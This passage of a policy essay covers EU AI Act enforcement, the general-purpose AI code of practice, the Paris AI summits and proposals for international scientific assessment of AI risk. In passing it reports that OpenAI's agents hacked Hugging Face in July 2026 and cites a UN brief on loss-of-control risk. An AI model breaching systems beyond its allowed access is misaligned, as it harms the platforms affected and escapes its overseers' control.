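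He connected these suspicions to an older French policy. Macron had repeatedly called for a European "third way", separate from the United States and China, and had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. Open-source AI, which other developers can use and adapt, suits this policy because it makes countries less dependent on a few American suppliers. France also had its own example in Mistral, a company that investors had recently valued at $2 billion and whose strategy relied heavily on open-source models.

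Pouget found the message appealing but warned that France had to convince other countries that its concerns were not "simply about protecting France's own would-be international AI champions". Macron's interest in openness is years older than Mistral, which offers France some support, but the company's conduct makes the case harder to make. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Bourgeot, in *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, notes that Mistral had campaigned for a looser act as a champion of open source and then announced a turn towards proprietary models. Pouget wrote five months after the Microsoft deal but did not mention it, although it was the most obvious reason to doubt the French argument.

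### A code in place of standards

The high-risk standards are delayed, and no harmonised standard covers the duties of model providers either. Until one exists, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from companies and other groups, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a third on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

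The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, so model makers face much the same pressure to sign the code as the CV vendor faces to follow a harmonised standard.

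Pouget does not appear to have published a view of the code, but parts of it resemble what he and Zuhdi had recommended. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, which is close to their proposed set of facts for customers. The safety chapter sets out practices that the Commission describes as state of the art. This gives providers an answer to the question the two had left open, though the answer did not come from CEN and CENELEC. The code leaves out the guidance for companies that build on a model. All three chapters are for model makers, so the CV vendor still has to work out for itself how to test what it has bought.

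In their October 2023 letter to the future AI Office, Pouget and Laux warned that industry would be tempted to capture advisory bodies. They recalled an earlier EU expert group whose industry members had got the term "red lines", meaning banned uses of AI, removed from its final document. But five months later, Pouget and Zuhdi proposed that standards bodies work with a forum of the leading companies. The warning and the proposal are compatible if somebody independent makes the final decisions. The code's signatories now discuss how to apply it in their own taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

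Pouget and Laux also expected the AI Office to have little power to make decisions, which turned out to be wrong for general-purpose models. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through the office. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

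The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office also opened a channel for companies to report problems with models they build on, where the CV vendor could complain if its supplier's documentation is poor.

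The requests followed several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, although with 36 evaluators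 it probably cannot check many.

Mistral has since accepted the law. Mensch called the final text "perfectly manageable" soon after the deal. In March 2025 he still considered the act premature and too focused on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reports that he saw Europe's fragmented market as a bigger problem. Mistral's warnings in 2023 may still have been sincere, since it was objecting to a stricter text than the one that passed. But Mensch had also said that nothing in the models' behaviour could justify regulating them as well as their uses. The final law does so, and his company signed the accompanying code.

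## Getting governments to agree on AI's risks

The AI Act binds only companies that do business in the EU, and nearly all leading general-purpose models come from the United States and China. In 2024 Pouget turned to the wider question of how governments with different interests could agree on what these models might do.

### Advice for the Paris summit

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits. Meeting at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including France, signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced systems. South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, dropping "safety" from the title and adding innovation and inclusion as themes. France was to host the next in February 2025.

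In his July 2024 essay, Pouget encouraged France to build the summit around openness and innovation. Many governments worried most about missing AI's benefits, so these themes would attract more of them than talk of future dangers. France also had the standing to lead because it ranked third in the world for notable models, and China and India found it easier to deal with than Washington or Brussels.

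But Pouget warned France against simply denying the risks, since public and expert opinion both favoured caution. He wanted France to offer its own plan, starting with risks that more countries cared about, such as concentrated power, lost jobs and the erasure of languages and cultures. France would then have to show that open development handled these risks better than security controls. He also advised it not to go back on earlier agreements, because doing so would antagonise allies and make its vision less credible.

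France followed the first part of this advice. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from safety to "action", which mostly meant adopting AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people. France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, one of the risks Pouget had suggested.

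The Paris summit's declaration offered little on the dangers of advanced AI. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that it says nothing concrete about safety and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned and which had come out a week earlier. According to TVC News, governments and companies had also agreed at Seoul to use the Paris summit to define thresholds of unacceptable risk. France let this earlier work drop without openly renouncing it, though the declaration commends Bletchley's role.

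The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A UK spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The US government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Pouget's warning about antagonising allies, written before Trump's re-election, fits the British complaint well but the American one badly, because a declaration built around the broader risks he recommended would probably have irritated the Trump administration just as much.

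Pouget does not appear to have published anything about the summit afterwards. France has since moved towards the second half of his advice. In June 2026 President Macron called for stronger international regulation of AI, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). On 9 November France issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and beyond the power of any one state or company to manage. It also calls for AI to be "widely available to all", an older French theme.

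*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the call. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak. The call is something like the positive plan for risks that Pouget wanted, but only about a tenth as many governments back it as backed France's 2025 declaration.

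### Why one report is not enough

Pouget also proposed that governments agree on the evidence before they negotiate over what to do. The August 2024 paper came out of an expert workshop that Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held that July. Pouget and Dennis contributed equally to it. According to the paper, authorship "does not imply agreement with every point", so its details are not necessarily Pouget's own views.

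Everyone's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In his November 2024 article for OECD.AI, Pouget traced it to two meetings of scientists in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. Governments set up the panel in 1988, and in 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence on global climate".

He saw several reasons why AI would be harder. Climate scientists have large public datasets and models that help them predict outcomes, while AI researchers have no accepted method for long-range forecasting, and expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries. Much of the evidence also belongs to companies. Industry produced 51 notable models in 2023, while universities produced 15. Over 70 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry by 2022, so the people who could evaluate the evidence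 increasingly worked for the companies that held it. Pouget thought the biggest problem was time. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the industry expected human-level AI within three years.

An ideal assessment would be inclusive, fast, rigorous and politically accepted. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single organisation can manage all four, because each makes another harder to achieve.

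The first difficulty is deciding what a report should cover. One that covers only the dangers of advanced AI may put off countries that care more about the technology's benefits, including China, France and many poorer countries. If the report covers everything, it takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about, and countries such as the United States and the UK may complain that it dilutes the focus on risks.

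Rigour also conflicts with speed. Official assessments usually rely on peer-reviewed research, but AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for review, and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. A report that uses this material has to vet it some other way and deal with companies choosing what to share. The paper suggests that trusted intermediaries could collect company data and remove confidential details before passing it on.

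A small group of scientists can work quickly, but governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write. Government involvement slows the work and may weaken it. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

The first International AI Safety Report, organised by the UK government, shows some of these trade-offs. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it, and an interim version appeared within about six months. To work that quickly, the UK set the procedures itself and gave Bengio full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the report did not cover AI's benefits. Ireland's representative published a dissent that called its tone "excessively negative".

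### Two reports and three possible hosts

The paper proposed splitting the work. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, and member states would help shape it. In the IPCC, scientists write the full assessment, and representatives of 195 governments then approve its summary line by line. The process typically takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues accepted that a UN report on AI would be slow and less independent, because they thought officials who negotiated the text would get to know the evidence and each other.

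A second body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The report would continue Bengio's work but with a permanent host institution, lasting funding and wider participation.

The paper compared three possible hosts on competence, independence, robustness and inclusiveness. A competent host has expertise, resources and connections. An independent one is free from capture by any government, company or point of view, and a robust one can keep working through political and commercial disputes. An inclusive host would draw in a diverse group of countries, including at least those most involved in developing advanced AI.

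| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The AI safety institutes are government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, where Pouget later worked. The British and American ones had good technical staff and close ties to industry, but the institutes were new and varied greatly in size and purpose. Their network was small and friendly, which made serious disputes unlikely but also made it unrepresentative. Ten countries and the EU had committed to founding institutes, but China had not.

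The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long produced yearly expert reports and had already done substantial work on AI. It makes decisions by consensus, which limits its independence, and its members had begun to disagree about advanced AI. It had ways of working with non-members, but China was unlikely to join as an equal.

The International Science Council rates strongly on independence and inclusiveness because it is not a government body and brings together scientific organisations from around the world. But it had only recently expanded its work on AI, and it usually raises money project by project, so a disagreement among funders could stop the report.

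Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial and relative, and did not choose a best option. But their minimum for inclusiveness, that the countries building advanced AI take part, would narrow the choice. It would require including China, and only the Science Council had an obvious way to do that on equal terms.

The two reports would be mutually supportive but independent. The UN could sign an agreement asking for the independent yearly report as one input to its own, and the two bodies could share experts or send observers to each other's meetings. But if the independent report had to wait for the UN's, or match its conclusions, it would lose the speed that justified it. The paper pointed out that a good report can be influential without any formal link, as the UK's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change was.

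### What governments set up instead

A year after the paper appeared, the UN created a panel on AI, but made it scientific rather than intergovernmental. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. They must produce one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it, and they may add shorter briefs. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

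Governments influence who sits on the panel but have little say over what it writes. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel briefs the Assembly up to twice a year and hears its views. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat.

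This most resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues had judged less suitable for AI. Governments supply that committee with data and review its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues argued that this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. The AI panel covers a fast-moving subject, its mandate includes economics, and its terms don't even give governments a right to review drafts.

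The other report has continued much as before. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text. That matches the paper's plan for an independent report, except that the report still has no permanent international host. Pouget and colleagues had accepted that the UK might need to carry on, but only as a stopgap.

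The Safety Report and the UN panel have divided the subject between them. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel, and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. The panel cites the Safety Report. Bengio, who leads the Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The paper had recommended overlapping experts, but sharing a leader goes further, and any political attack on Bengio would now affect both reports.

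There appears to be no formal agreement of the kind the paper proposed. In July, Finlay (2026) still described the Safety Report and similar projects as "largely moving in isolation" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted the UN to connect these projects.

The paper's two reports were supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses, with the slow one winning over governments and the quick one keeping up with the science. Instead, governments have ended up with two quick reports by scientists. Governments discuss the UN panel's findings only after publication, at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days.

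### The case for a scientist-led UN panel

Pouget and colleagues expected a purely scientific UN process to dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The panel's first year gives some evidence on both points.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, it issued a brief on the incident. The UN's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. An IPCC-style process could not have moved this fast. If it had started in August 2025 and taken the usual five to seven years, its first report would have arrived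 between 2030 and 2032. That timeline is hard to reconcile with Pouget's own view that time was the biggest challenge.

In its report, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives little detail. The report covers seven areas, from agriculture to child safety, in under 40 pages, and its chapter on security, wider systems and the environment is about three pages long. The Safety Report has about eight pages on loss of control alone. This lends some support to the concern about dilution raised in the paper, although the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

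Legitimacy is harder to judge. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States is also missing from the Safety Report's list of nominating countries, which includes China. The paper's assessment of possible hosts raised concerns about how to include China, but the United States is the government that is absent. Two American academics sit on the UN panel, but they don't represent their government.

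Giving member states a stronger role might not have helped, because a government that opposes the panel's existence would hardly have been easier to satisfy if it could also contest every line of the summary. Even agreeing on the panel's terms was difficult. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes an "arduous" negotiation led by Costa Rica and Spain. Its author, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, argues that governments need a shared technical understanding before they can make any global commitment. On this view, it makes sense to let scientists finish their work before politicians argue about it.

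A UN panel, with members from every region, would also help the many countries that cannot assess advanced models themselves, because they would receive the same evidence at the same time as the countries that build the models. Pouget and colleagues partly conceded this point in 2024, writing that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

Excluding governments does not remove politics, though. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes machines that learn and act but leaves out the people who develop and train them. He argues that this wording, which the panel apparently chose for neutrality, obscures who is accountable and could lead national policies to make the same omission. The panel also depends on donors, a financial weakness that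 the paper saw in the International Science Council. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which it could not have done its work.

The main argument for the paper's version is that governments can easily ignore findings they had no part in. The paper's appendix gives the example of the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, whose scientists work largely free of government negotiation. They have produced robust findings on climate change in Antarctica, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

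The UN will have a chance to avoid the same result in 2027. The chairs of the second Global Dialogue must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly may also decide that year whether to continue the panel.
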